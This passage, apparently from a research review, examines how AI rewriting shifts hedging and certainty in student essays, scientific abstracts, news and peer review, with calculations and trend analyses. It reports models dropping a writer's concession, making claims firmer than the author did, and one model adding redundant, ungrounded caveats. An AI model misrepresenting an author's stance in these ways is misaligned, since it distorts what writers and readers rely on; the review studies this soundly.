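A text can also become less committed by not taking a side. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. 45 had to write alone, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the second group had the model write a large part of the essay.

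Another model then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of the heavy users would have. The heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were just as satisfied with them.

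The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write for them, so the model may not have caused the whole difference.

Neutrality is also different from hedging. "Money probably leads to happiness" takes a side but hedges it with "probably". "Money clearly makes some people happier and others more miserable" is neutral on the question, but "clearly" makes the claim firmer. If models steer people towards the second kind of sentence, public writing could become less opinionated while sounding just as certain. A method that tracks each claim would classify this change differently from hedging, because the original answer has disappeared instead of becoming weaker.

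In the same research, models did not always move writing towards neutrality. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when models revised student essays about self-driving cars, the essays tended to shift towards support for the technology. One student had granted that "both sides make valid points" before deciding in favour. GPT-5-mini dropped that concession and wrote that "a careful assessment" showed the benefits to be greater.

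The models also made the essays more emotional. In general revisions, they increased positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%. But emotional wording doesn't necessarily express certainty, and neither does the cheerful tone of AI-written websites.

### Essays written from scratch

When writing whole essays, an earlier generation of ChatGPT used fewer hedges and boosters than students did. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared 145 argumentative essays by British students with 145 that GPT-4 wrote on the same topics, such as fox hunting and the lottery. GPT-4 used 7.46 hedges and 3.05 boosters per 1,000 words, while the students used 21.25 hedges and 9.88 boosters.

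Hedges and boosters both fell by about two-thirds, so the balance between them hardly changed, but the proportion of plain statements increased. Jiang and Hyland conclude that GPT-4 made considerably more unequivocal assertions, but their prompt asked for a persuasive style, which may have discouraged hedging. The students also used more of these markers than writers of research articles do, so they may have been overusing them. GPT-4 had no draft to work from, so the comparison doesn't show whether it would have removed hedges such as "perhaps" from a student's text.

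People who edit AI drafts sometimes make them more cautious. According to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), clinicians who replaced passages in AI-drafted medical notes removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. Most of the replaced passages had no hedges before or after, so the change in tone was not widespread. But the result suggests that writers who are responsible for the final text and know the case may edit out some of a model's confidence.

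### Why the studies point in different directions

These results are compatible with Belem and colleagues' finding that models usually made claims sound more confident when paraphrasing or simplifying them, because the studies gave models different tasks and looked for different changes.

| Source | Request | Models | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | Paraphrase, simplify or rewrite as news | Several companies' models from spring 2026 or earlier | Which version sounds surer | Usually surer, with exceptions |
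| Jha and colleagues | Make more polished and compelling | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 | Hedges removed, promotional words and unsupported numbers added | Surer |
| *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* | Polish | 12 models, up to GPT-6-astra | Ungrounded qualifications | No increase |
| *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* | Prepare for peer review | The same 12 models | Ungrounded qualifications, claims softened or retracted | Less sure, mainly with recent GPT versions |
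| Chang | Expand into a rigorous report | GPT-6.1 Sol | Defensive statements | More caveats |
| Jiang and Hyland | Write a persuasive essay | GPT-4 | Hedges and boosters | Fewer of both than students |

Differences in what users asked for probably explain much of the gap. A user who asks for a paraphrase wants the same content in other words and doesn't suggest that anyone will attack the claim. A user who mentions reviewers is telling the model to look for weaknesses, and because the model can't run another experiment, adding a caveat is an easy way to address one. The average effect on published papers would therefore depend heavily on how many authors ask for a polish and how many for help with reviewers.

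The original texts also differed in how much more or less confident a rewrite could make them. Jha and colleagues started with hedged paragraphs, so the models had many hedges to remove. The peer-review experiment used passages in which authors promote and interpret their work. A model can soften a claim that a method is the best available, but it can hardly strengthen it.

Newer models may behave differently too. Belem and colleagues tested no GPT version later than 5.4, and the large increase in caveats began with GPT-5.5. That increase doesn't show that newer models are generally more cautious, because Claude Opus 5.5, which is also recent, added few caveats to single paragraphs, and even GPT-6-astra added none when it polished text.

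Finally, the same edit can raise confidence under one measure and lower it under another. Suppose a model changes "Our filter may reduce noise" to "Our filter reduces noise in the evaluated settings". A judge comparing the two might call the new version more confident, because "may" has gone. A coder looking for caveats would count "in the evaluated settings" as a new ungrounded qualification, because it adds a vague limit. Both would be right, since the new claim is both firmer and narrower. To tell whether results differ because of the request or the measure, researchers would need to have the same models polish, paraphrase and defend the same paragraphs, then score every version both ways.

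## Calculating the expected shift and checking it against published text

The effect of AI rewriting on a kind of writing depends on how much of that writing models edit and how much more often they strengthen claims than weaken them. Multiplying the two suggests that, on balance, between 1 and 7 of every 100 claims on the web have become firmer, if several generous assumptions hold. Published research only partly supports this estimate. Hedging fell sharply in machine-learning abstracts after ChatGPT's release, probably by more than AI editing alone can explain, but in medical preprints its trend turned upward.

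### The calculation

The expected effect on a whole collection is:

expected net shift = share of text edited × (chance a claim becomes firmer − chance it becomes weaker)

In the experiment closest to ordinary editing, Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite whole abstracts. The table gives the percentage of claims each model made firmer, the percentage it made weaker, and the net difference. The last three columns multiply that difference by three estimates of the share of text that AI wrote or edited: 10% of all web pages, 35% of dated pages newer than ChatGPT, and 68% of open-access biomedical abstracts in December 2025.

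| Model | Firmer | Weaker | Net | Net shift at 10% | At 35% | At 68% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.3 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.0 | 1.8 | 19.2 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.7 | 2.1 | 20.6 | 2.1 | 7.2 | 14.0 |

If the share is 10%, about 1 to 2 claims in 100 become firmer on balance, and if it is 35%, about 3 to 7 do. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on nearly a quarter of web pages across all languages, which would give 2 to 5 claims in 100. The shift could be larger in biomedical abstracts, at 5 to 14 in 100, because models edit so many of them.

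These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are more likely to be too high than too low. They also count claims without measuring how much each one changed. When models rewrote single sentences, most changes in certainty were slight.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats all flagged text as a human draft that a model rewrote, but much of it may have had no human draft. Among flagged newspaper articles, 43% mixed human and AI passages. If the same share of flagged web pages began as human drafts, the 35% share used in the calculation would fall to 15%, and the expected shift would fall to between 1 and 3 claims in 100.

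The calculation also assumes that authors accept every edit. If they undid half of Claude Haiku's changes that made a claim firmer and kept all those that made one weaker, the net difference would fall from 19.2 to 8.7 points, and the expected shift at a 35% share would fall from 6.7 to 3.0 points.

The medical notes in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* suggest that some writers do make AI wording less confident. Among sections that sounded more or less certain after clinicians replaced AI wording, 58% became less certain and 42% more certain. When doctors swapped one hedge for another, the most common change was "likely" for "possibly", which they made 71 times. But the AI had drafted these notes from recorded conversations, and doctors may check a diagnosis more carefully than other people check an AI-polished version of their own paragraph.

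The last assumption is that the tasks in the experiment resemble what people ask for. Belem and colleagues combined paraphrases with one-sentence summaries, and summaries may lose more hedges. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* reports that six models, when simply asked to polish a paragraph, weakened or narrowed between 3 and 11% of claims. The models that rewrote abstracts weakened only 2 to 4%. If GPT-5.4-nano weakened 11% of claims when polishing, its net effect would be almost zero. That rate is probably too high, because the polished paragraphs came from parts of papers where authors argue for their work, which contain more strong claims to weaken.

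Finally, both studies track the claims that were in the original, but a revision can also drop claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, models criticized and revised the same paragraphs three times, and 24 to 30% of the original claims disappeared. Even if no surviving sentence changes, a paper will sound surer if models mostly drop its tentative claims, and more cautious if they mostly drop its boldest ones.

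### When the shift turns negative

The expected shift reverses, towards less certainty, if enough people ask for revisions that add caveats. When GPT-6-astra prepared paragraphs for peer review, it softened or retracted about 46% of their claims. If it also strengthened 10%, which is a guess, the net shift would be 36 points towards less certainty. If 35% of all text were revised this way, a net total of about 13 claims in 100 would become weaker.

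In practice, some authors ask for a polish and others for help with reviewers. If r is the share of edited texts that models prepare for review, the average effect of an edit is:

average effect = (1 − r) × gain from ordinary rewriting − r × loss from review revision

The average shift is zero when r, the share of edited texts that are review revisions, equals the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. With a gain of 7.6 points and a loss of 36, the average turns negative once r passes 17%. With a gain of 20.6 points, it turns negative at 36%. If GPT-6-astra strengthened no claims, the thresholds would be 14% and 31%.

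The answer is very different for Claude Opus 5.5, which softened or retracted only about 12% of claims after the same request. If it also strengthened 10%, its loss would be 2.4 points, and the average would turn negative only if review revisions made up at least 76% to 90% of edited texts. So papers could become more cautious if most researchers used GPT-6-astra to prepare them for review, but might become more confident if they used Claude. Nobody has measured how often researchers make each kind of request.

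### Hedges in machine-learning abstracts

If ordinary rewriting dominates, hedges should have become rarer in fields where many authors use AI. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) covers 44,946 papers from four leading conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025, with 16,754 submitted before ChatGPT's release and 28,192 after it. It reports how often the abstracts use ten hedges, including "may", "could", "suggest" and "likely", and seven assertive verbs, including "show", "prove" and "outperform".

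Hedges fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to 1.45 afterwards, a drop of 22.8%. Assertive verbs hardly changed, going from 9.29 to 9.25. Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so a change in length does not explain the drop. On average, 100 abstracts contained about 33 of these hedges in the first period and 26 in the second. Most abstracts had none in either period, and a regular reader would hardly notice the difference.

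Two of the four conferences, ICML and EMNLP, appear in the collection only from 2023 onwards, so the overall comparison is partly between different conferences. But hedges also fell within the two conferences covered in both periods, by 31.1% at NeurIPS and 20.7% at ICLR. The number of ICLR papers drops from 3,783 for 2023 to 2,258 for 2024, while the NeurIPS and ICML samples grow, so the mix of accepted and rejected papers may also have changed, which could affect even these within-conference comparisons.

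Jang and colleagues found that hedges became rarer but assertive verbs did not become more common. They argue that changing research norms would have caused both changes, so they suspect that language models are removing expressions of doubt. This argument is weak, because Yang and Guo found the same pattern in physics and mechanical engineering long before language models.

A stable total can also hide changes in individual words. The *SciZoom* list includes both "confirm", which Bekkerman and colleagues found rose sharply, and "show", which they found declined. Authors could have replaced "show" with "confirm" without changing the total.

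### Did the trend change after ChatGPT?

A simple comparison of before and after can't separate a new change from an old trend. An interrupted time series can do this better. Researchers fit a straight line to the monthly averages before an event and allow the line to jump and bend when the event happens:

monthly average = starting level + old slope × months + jump + change in slope × months since the event

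If nothing new happened, the jump and the change in slope should both be close to zero, even if the old trend was steep.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, applied this method to the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, with November 2022 as the event. Three of their four collections come from the preprint archive arXiv and cover artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology from January 2015 to April 2026. The fourth comes from medRxiv, a similar archive for medicine, and starts in June 2019.

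The slope of the hedging trend decreased in all three arXiv collections and increased in medRxiv, but these changes don't show whether hedges became rarer or more common. Suppose hedges had been rising by 4 per 100,000 words a year and then rose by only 1. The slope would have changed by −3, but hedges would still have become more common each year. Similarly, the increase in medRxiv's slope could mean that hedging rose or that it fell more slowly.

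The researchers also extended the old trend line through 2023 and 2024 and measured how far the real figures were above or below it. This check can detect a temporary change that a single new slope would miss. The table gives both results for hedges and for words that express certainty. Both are in standard deviations of the monthly averages before ChatGPT, a measure of how much those averages normally varied. Slope changes are per year.

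| Abstracts | Hedges: change in slope | Hedges: gap from old trend, 2023–24 | Certainty words: change in slope | Certainty words: gap from old trend, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | −1.31 | 0.09 (not significant) | 1.10 (not significant) | 3.43 |
| Statistics | −0.98 | −0.89 | 0.70 | 1.50 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 | −0.94 | 0.65 (not significant) | 2.46 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.98 |

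Hubarava and Ineichen conclude that their results don't support a universal move towards assertiveness. This is right for hedges, which moved in different directions, but less clear for certainty words, which were above their old trend in all four collections in 2023–24. In medicine, both hedges and certainty words rose above their old trends, so counting only one would be misleading.

The medical result counts against the idea that AI editing generally removes hedges. Models edit a large share of biomedical abstracts, so medicine should have shown one of the clearest falls in hedging. The newest GPT versions tend to add caveats, but that can't explain the result, because hedging was already above trend in 2023–24, before those versions existed.

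The pandemic might explain this, because the medRxiv collection has only 41 months of data from before ChatGPT, and COVID dominated most of them. If medical authors wrote unusually during those months, the earlier trend would be a poor baseline for later years. The arXiv collections have almost eight years of data from before ChatGPT, so their trend lines are more reliable.

Even there, November 2022 may not be a sharp turning point. Hubarava and Ineichen repeated the analysis with false event dates from 2018 to 2021 and often found changes in the same direction, which suggests that some of the drift began earlier. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the five features they report for this check don't include hedging.

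### Does the fall in hedging fit the share of edited abstracts?

The *SciZoom* result provides a test of whether AI editing could have caused the whole fall. If models edited some abstracts and all other abstracts stayed as they were, then:

fall in hedging = share of abstracts edited × share of their hedges that editing removed

Hedges fell by 22.8%. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts by September 2024. If models edited 22.5% of abstracts, even removing every hedge from them would produce slightly less than the observed fall. At NeurIPS, hedges fell by 31.1%, which is more than edits to 22.5% of abstracts could produce.

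But part of the fall may continue an older decline. Hedges in *Science* became about 2.2% rarer each year between 1997 and 2021. In *SciZoom*, the average paper from after ChatGPT is about two and a half years newer than the average earlier paper. If hedging in machine learning had been declining as fast as in *Science*, it would have fallen by around 6% without AI, leaving about 18% to explain. The table shows what share of hedges editing would have to remove in each case.

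| Share of abstracts edited | Hedges removed, to explain the whole fall | Hedges removed, after allowing for an older decline |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 101% (impossible) | 81% |
| 35% | 65% | 52% |
| 50% | 46% | 36% |
| 68% | 34% | 27% |

It seems plausible that a thorough rewrite would remove a third of an abstract's hedges, but not four-fifths. Either models edited many more abstracts than the 22.5% estimate suggests, people who wrote without AI also hedged less, or something else contributed.

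The share could easily be higher. Liang and colleagues' method barely detects proofreading, and Geng and Trotta's estimate for similar abstracts in early 2024 was about twice as high. Papers from 2025 make up 43% of the post-ChatGPT papers in *SciZoom*, and AI use kept growing that year. But the post-ChatGPT group also includes papers from 2023, when far fewer authors used AI, so an average share of 68% for the whole period would be surprising.

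The trend study also gives a reason to suspect that hedging was already declining before ChatGPT. In 2023–24, hedging in artificial intelligence preprints was almost exactly where the earlier trend predicted. If that trend had been flat and the conference abstracts had followed it, the whole fall in *SciZoom* would have to come from the 2025 papers, and hedges in those papers would have to be about 52% rarer than before ChatGPT. An earlier decline would make the two results easier to reconcile. They could also differ because preprints include many papers that never appear at a leading conference.

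### Which abstracts changed

One way to find the cause is to check whether hedges disappeared mainly from abstracts that show signs of AI editing. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* does this for 149,452 engineering abstracts from 2000 to 2025. It classes abstracts as likely AI-influenced if they contain at least two common and two rare words from a list of AI markers. This rule flagged 1,701 abstracts from 2024 and 2025, and fewer than 1% of those from before 2023.

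Hedging fell noticeably from about 2024, mostly in the flagged abstracts but also slightly in the rest. Some of the unflagged abstracts were probably AI-edited too, because the rule flagged 18.8% of abstracts from 2025 while the study's own estimate for the whole collection was 26.9%. On those figures, the rule missed AI influence in about one in ten unflagged abstracts. The slight fall in unflagged abstracts might also come from people who picked up the new style by reading it.

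This is better evidence of AI's role than a comparison of years, but the way the abstracts were selected may exaggerate that role. "Demonstrate" is one of the common marker words, and "the results demonstrate" takes the place of "the results suggest." The rule may therefore pick out abstracts that would have sounded confident even without AI. Researchers could check this by testing whether older abstracts with the same marker words also contained fewer hedges, but the study left flagged abstracts from before 2023 out of its comparison.

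The study also counts hedges per sentence instead of per word. Sentences in flagged abstracts were about one word shorter than the usual 25, so they would contain around 4% fewer hedges even if authors hedged at the same rate per word.

### Changing topics

Hedging could also fall because researchers moved to subjects that need less of it. For instance, an abstract reporting a score on a standard test may need fewer hedges than one explaining why a method works.

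But the mix of topics would have to change dramatically to account for the whole fall in *SciZoom*. Suppose abstracts on one kind of subject contain 2.2 hedges per 1,000 words and those on another contain 1.2. To lower the average from 1.88 to 1.45, the first kind would have to shrink from 68% of papers to 25%. Jang and colleagues did not control for topic, and machine learning has shifted heavily towards language models since 2022, so topics could well have contributed, but a swing that large between such different kinds of writing seems unlikely.

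Hubarava and Ineichen grouped the abstracts in each collection into as many as ten topics and repeated their analysis within each topic. Style changed in several topics, including ones unrelated to language models, so it is unlikely that one fast-growing topic caused all the changes. The analysis doesn't measure how much the changing mix of topics contributed.

### What word lists miss

Unlike Yang and Guo, all three studies count words without checking each one in context. "Appear" expresses doubt in "the gains appear large" but not in "objects that appear in the photo". If computer vision papers became rarer, the count of hedges might fall even though authors were as cautious as before.

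A more serious problem is that GPT-6-astra often adds caveats that the results "do not establish" something. These weaken a claim, but a word count would treat them as assertive, because "establish" is one of the seven assertive verbs on the *SciZoom* list and the phrase contains none of the ten hedges. When preparing paragraphs for review, GPT-6-astra wrote 6.6 sentences per 1,000 words about what the results don't show. If many authors began to use it this way, a word count could record a rise in assertive language while papers became more cautious. This doesn't affect the *SciZoom* results, because the papers predate the model, but it could distort a similar count of papers from late 2026.

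Word counts also miss most of the changes that Belem and colleagues' judge detected. If the average machine-learning abstract makes five claims, 100 abstracts make 500. With a net effect of 8 to 21 points, rewriting them all would strengthen about 40 to 105 more claims than it weakened. But before ChatGPT, those abstracts contained only about 33 of the listed hedges, so removing every one couldn't account for even 40. Most of the extra certainty would have to come from other changes, such as replacing "we find evidence of" with "we discover". The comparison is loose because Belem and colleagues used abstracts from the social and life sciences, which may hedge more, but it shows that a fall in hedging can't directly confirm the calculated shift. To test the shift, a judge would need to compare matched claims from similar papers before and after 2022.

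The results also apply only to abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) points out that hedging varies between sections of a paper as well as between fields. Authors who cut a "may" from the abstract could still explain their doubts in the discussion section.

### News and the wider web

There seem to be no comparable counts of hedges before and after ChatGPT for news or general web text. Studies of those texts have mostly measured how much of the writing is AI-generated. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), for example, examines whether the share of AI-generated text in different kinds of news media rose after ChatGPT's release. The large web studies didn't measure expressed certainty either.

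The calculation therefore has no published check outside research writing. For newspapers, even the direction of the shift is uncertain. In Belem and colleagues' test of news rewriting, Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted claims towards more certainty by a net 30 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 shifted them towards less by a net 16. The newspaper audit flagged 9.1% of articles. If one of these models had rewritten all of the flagged articles from human drafts, the net effect across all the audited articles would have been to make about 3 claims in 100 firmer with Gemini, or between 1 and 2 in 100 weaker with GPT-5.4.

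A shift that small would be hard to find in newspapers, because how much journalists hedge also depends on the news. They write "could" and "might" more often during an election campaign than in the week after the vote. Press releases would be a better place to look, because AI text is common in them and companies issue many releases of the same type every year, such as quarterly results and product launches. Researchers could compare how often hedges appear in each type before and after ChatGPT came out.

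## Finding out what reviewers reward

The calculation of the expected shift left out what happens to a text after its author finishes it. If reviewers accept firmly worded papers more often, or readers cite and share them more, authors have a reason to keep a model's firmer wording and to imitate it in their next paper. They have a reason to add caveats instead if cautious papers do better. In experiments, AI reviewers marked down papers full of hedges, but also paragraphs that had lost their explicit caveats. Almost all the evidence on human reviewers is correlational.

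### How a small preference adds up

Suppose half of the papers submitted to a journal are firmly worded, half are cautiously worded, and the research in both groups is equally good. If reviewers accept 33% of the firm papers and 30% of the cautious ones, firm papers make up 52% of those accepted, which no reader would notice. But if the next group of authors copies the mix of styles they read, and reviewers keep the same preference, the effect compounds:

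odds of firm wording after n rounds = starting odds × (acceptance rate if firm / acceptance rate if cautious)ⁿ

After ten rounds, 72% of accepted papers would be firmly worded. This could happen even if AI models raised certainty as often as they lowered it, because reviewers would reject more of the weakened versions than the strengthened ones.

Real selection is probably slower, because authors copy only part of what they read and many rejected papers later appear in another journal. The preference may also fade as firm wording becomes common.

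### Confident and cautious versions of the same paper

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers have such a preference. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in a high-confidence and a low-confidence version. The prompts told Claude not to change results, numbers or the scope of claims. Six models then reviewed the papers, one version at a time, and gave each version an overall rating from 1 to 10.

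The table gives the average ratings. Its last two columns show how often only one of the two rewrites scored above 4.5, which the researchers treated as the threshold for acceptance.

| Reviewer | Original | High confidence | Low confidence | Only high accepted | Only low accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
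| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewer models rated the high-confidence versions above the low-confidence ones, by between 0.14 and 0.78 points on average. These differences are small for any single paper. When the researchers had a model review the same paper ten times, its ratings typically varied by about half a point, or by more than a full point for Gemini. But the differences mostly favored the high-confidence version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored that version higher in 40% of cases and the low-confidence version higher in 6%. All six models also scored the high-confidence versions higher for evidence, although the evidence was the same.

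Rewriting alone doesn't explain the gap. The researchers also made versions that resembled the English of native and non-native speakers, and no reviewer significantly favored either in its overall rating.

If Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 30% of low-confidence papers, the 18-point difference means it would accept 48% of high-confidence ones. If equal numbers of each were submitted, high-confidence papers would make up 62% of those accepted after one round. However, few authors hedge nearly as much as the low-confidence versions do. At 6,000 words, an original paper would contain about 9 hedges, its high-confidence version 5 and its low-confidence version 82.

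The comparison with the originals is therefore closer to a real author's choice. All six models rated the low-confidence versions significantly below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the high-confidence versions significantly above the originals, while Claude and Gemini rated those versions significantly below. The experiment gives good evidence that heavy hedging lowers ratings, but much less evidence that sounding surer than usual raises them.

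The prompts told Claude Opus 5 to delete all references to appendices, while the originals presumably kept theirs. This may have lowered the rewrites' scores, because a reviewer might give an author credit for a proof or an extra test that the text says is in an appendix, even without seeing it. That could explain why Gemini rated both rewrites more than half a point below the original.

### Which words cost points

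The high-confidence versions had both fewer hedges and more boosters, so Macharla Vasu and colleagues changed only one of these at a time. They used simple software rules to edit the rewrites of all 504 papers and had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review the edited versions. The table shows how often the edited version scored higher or lower than the unedited one.

| Edit | GPT-5.5: higher / lower | Claude: higher / lower | Gemini: higher / lower |
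|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the high-confidence version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Remove boosters from the high-confidence version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
| Add boosters to the low-confidence version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Increasing hedges from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words significantly lowered scores from all three reviewers. Removing boosters significantly changed only Claude's scores. The human ratings behind one reward model showed a similar pattern.

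The last row is harder to explain, because adding boosters to the hedged papers also lowered their scores. A text that switches between sounding doubtful and sounding certain may read badly. Inserting words by rule may also have made the prose clumsy, which would explain some of the penalty for added hedges. Clumsiness can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5 wrote the original low-confidence versions fluently and they still scored worse.

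Some of those hedges may also have changed the meaning. In one of the researchers' examples, taken from their own paper, they "evaluate" two properties in the original but "attempt to assess" them in the low-confidence version. A reviewer could reasonably think less of a study whose authors seem unsure whether they carried it out. The experiment doesn't separate that kind of doubt from doubt about what a result means.

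### When caveats raise the score

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* found the opposite preference when Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored single paragraphs, again from 1 to 10. When models revised a paragraph to address a reviewer's likely concerns, often by adding caveats, it scored 0.69 to 1.29 points higher overall than when the same models only polished it.

Those versions differed in more than their caveats, so the team had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of them. If a sentence reported an improvement and then warned that it did not prove a general advantage, Grok kept the improvement and cut the warning. The average overall score fell by 0.82 points and the soundness score by 1.12. The AI reviewers criticized the trimmed paragraphs for broad claims and missing limitations.

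Trimming also shortened the text, and the more words Grok removed, the more the score fell. The overall drop was 0.41 points when Grok cut less than 15% of the words and 1.24 points when it cut more than 23%. Lost content may therefore explain part of the average drop, but the score fell even when Grok cut the least.

The AI reviewers sometimes criticized excessive caution, about five times as often in GPT-6-astra's reviewer versions as in its polished ones. But the reviews that criticized a GPT model's reviewer version for overcaution still gave it a higher overall score, on average, than the polished versions received. The AI reviewers also rated GPT-6-astra's reviewer versions as clearer, while four PhD students found them harder to read, rating them 5.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.75 for the polished ones.

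### Why the two experiments disagree

The amount of caution doesn't explain the difference. The low-confidence papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words. GPT-6-astra's paragraphs, before Grok trimmed them, contained about 14 ungrounded qualifications per 1,000 words, and each was a sentence or a large part of one.

The kind of caution probably matters more. "The method appears to improve accuracy" expresses doubt without giving a reason. "We did not test the method on longer texts" states a limit, so a reviewer who was about to raise that objection can see that the author has already dealt with it. Many of GPT-6-astra's caveats were redundant, but they were phrased like answers to objections.

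The reviewers also saw different amounts of evidence. A reviewer who has the whole paper can check a firm claim against the tables, but the same claim can look like an overstatement to a reviewer who has only one paragraph, because the supporting evidence may be somewhere else.

The instructions pushed in the same direction. The paragraph reviewers had to judge whether claims were "appropriately matched to the evidence the paragraph presents", which encourages higher scores for narrower claims. The prompt for whole papers told reviewers not to give "unwarranted benefit of the doubt" to vague sections, which could count against hedges. But when Macharla Vasu and colleagues removed that warning and most of the other guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still favored the high-confidence versions by about nine to one. So the prompt's wording was not the main cause, at least for Claude.

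If AI reviewers respond to the kind of caution a paper uses, they would favor papers that state their findings without hedging and list their limits separately. Hedges would then become rarer and explicit caveats more common. Researchers could test this by adding either hedges or explicit limits to the same full papers and giving every version to the same reviewers.

### How much AI reviewers can change

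AI reviewers' preferences matter less if people write most of the reviews. Pangram estimated that about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated. If scores in those reviews were 0.14 to 0.78 points lower for heavily hedged papers, and human reviewers were indifferent to hedging, those papers' average score would fall by only 0.03 to 0.16 points.

Human reviewers may not prefer the same papers as AI reviewers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave higher scores to papers written by AI than to matched papers written by people. The researchers showed the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps to people with graduate training in computer science, without revealing who had written each paper. Two people judged each pair, and they chose the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the AI paper in 10 (33.3%). With so few judgments, the result suggests that people disagree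 with the AI reviewers but does not firmly establish it.

AI reviewers could have more influence before submission. An author can submit whichever of several drafts a model scores highest. The model's preference then affects the paper even if every official reviewer is human.

### Human reviewers and audiences

Experiments that give a reviewer two versions of one paper can show that the wording caused a difference in score. Most research on human gatekeepers instead compares different papers or proposals, which differ in quality as well as wording. Most of it also measures promotional words rather than expressions of certainty.

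*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* analyzed more than 11,000 funded and rejected biomedical applications. After accounting for the applicants' earlier publications and grants, it found that promotional language could raise the odds of funding by more than 50%. A 50% increase in the odds would raise a 20% chance of funding to about 27%.

But the researchers suspect that the language partly reflects how innovative a proposal is. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, funded proposals with more promotional language led to papers in journals with higher impact factors, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles. If applicants use more promotional language for better ideas, reviewers could favor those proposals without being swayed by the language. The journal results can't show whether this happens, because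 editors and reviewers at prominent journals may like promotional language too.

The same problem affects the link between promotional abstracts and citations in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS*. Stavrova and colleagues also found that recent views on Web of Science, a database of research papers, were 37% higher for abstracts with about two more promotional words. The figure fell to 16% once the researchers accounted for the journal, year, field and other differences. These measured differences therefore accounted for more than half of the apparent effect, and unmeasured differences in quality might account for some of the rest.

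The link with citations also weakened between 1991 and 2023, by about 0.4% a year. At that rate, an advantage of 20% would shrink to about 6% after thirty years. Over the same period, the link with online mentions grew stronger. Stavrova and colleagues speculate that researchers have become more skeptical of promotional language, while the public is still drawn to it. If so, a bolder abstract might do little for an author among colleagues but still bring more attention in the news.

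### When polish stops signaling quality

AI may weaken these rewards further by making polished writing cheap. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied preprints posted since 2023 on three large archives and classed an abstract as AI-assisted if its word frequencies resembled those of abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability formula:

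complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

Long words strongly affect this score. Changing "use" to "utilize" five times in a 100-word abstract raises the score by about 8.5 points without making any claim more or less certain.

Among preprints with no sign of AI help, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The reversal also held for promotional words, which made up 1.64% of the words in AI-assisted abstracts on arXiv and 0.97% in the others.

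Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. This is plausible, but their data don't show that reviewers marked papers down for the language itself. Authors with weaker results may rely more on a model, and careful authors may edit its wording until the paper no longer looks AI-assisted. Reviewers may also have recognized words that models overuse and become suspicious. Each of these explanations would produce the same reversal, but only the last would give authors a reason to change their wording.

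To find out whether human reviewers reward confidence, researchers would need to randomly assign them different versions of the same paper. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small earlier study in which reviewers rated the same scientific content lower when the abstract's English resembled a non-native speaker's. A similar experiment could compare a version that says "may cause" with one that says "causes".

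## Testing how readers respond and whether norms adjust

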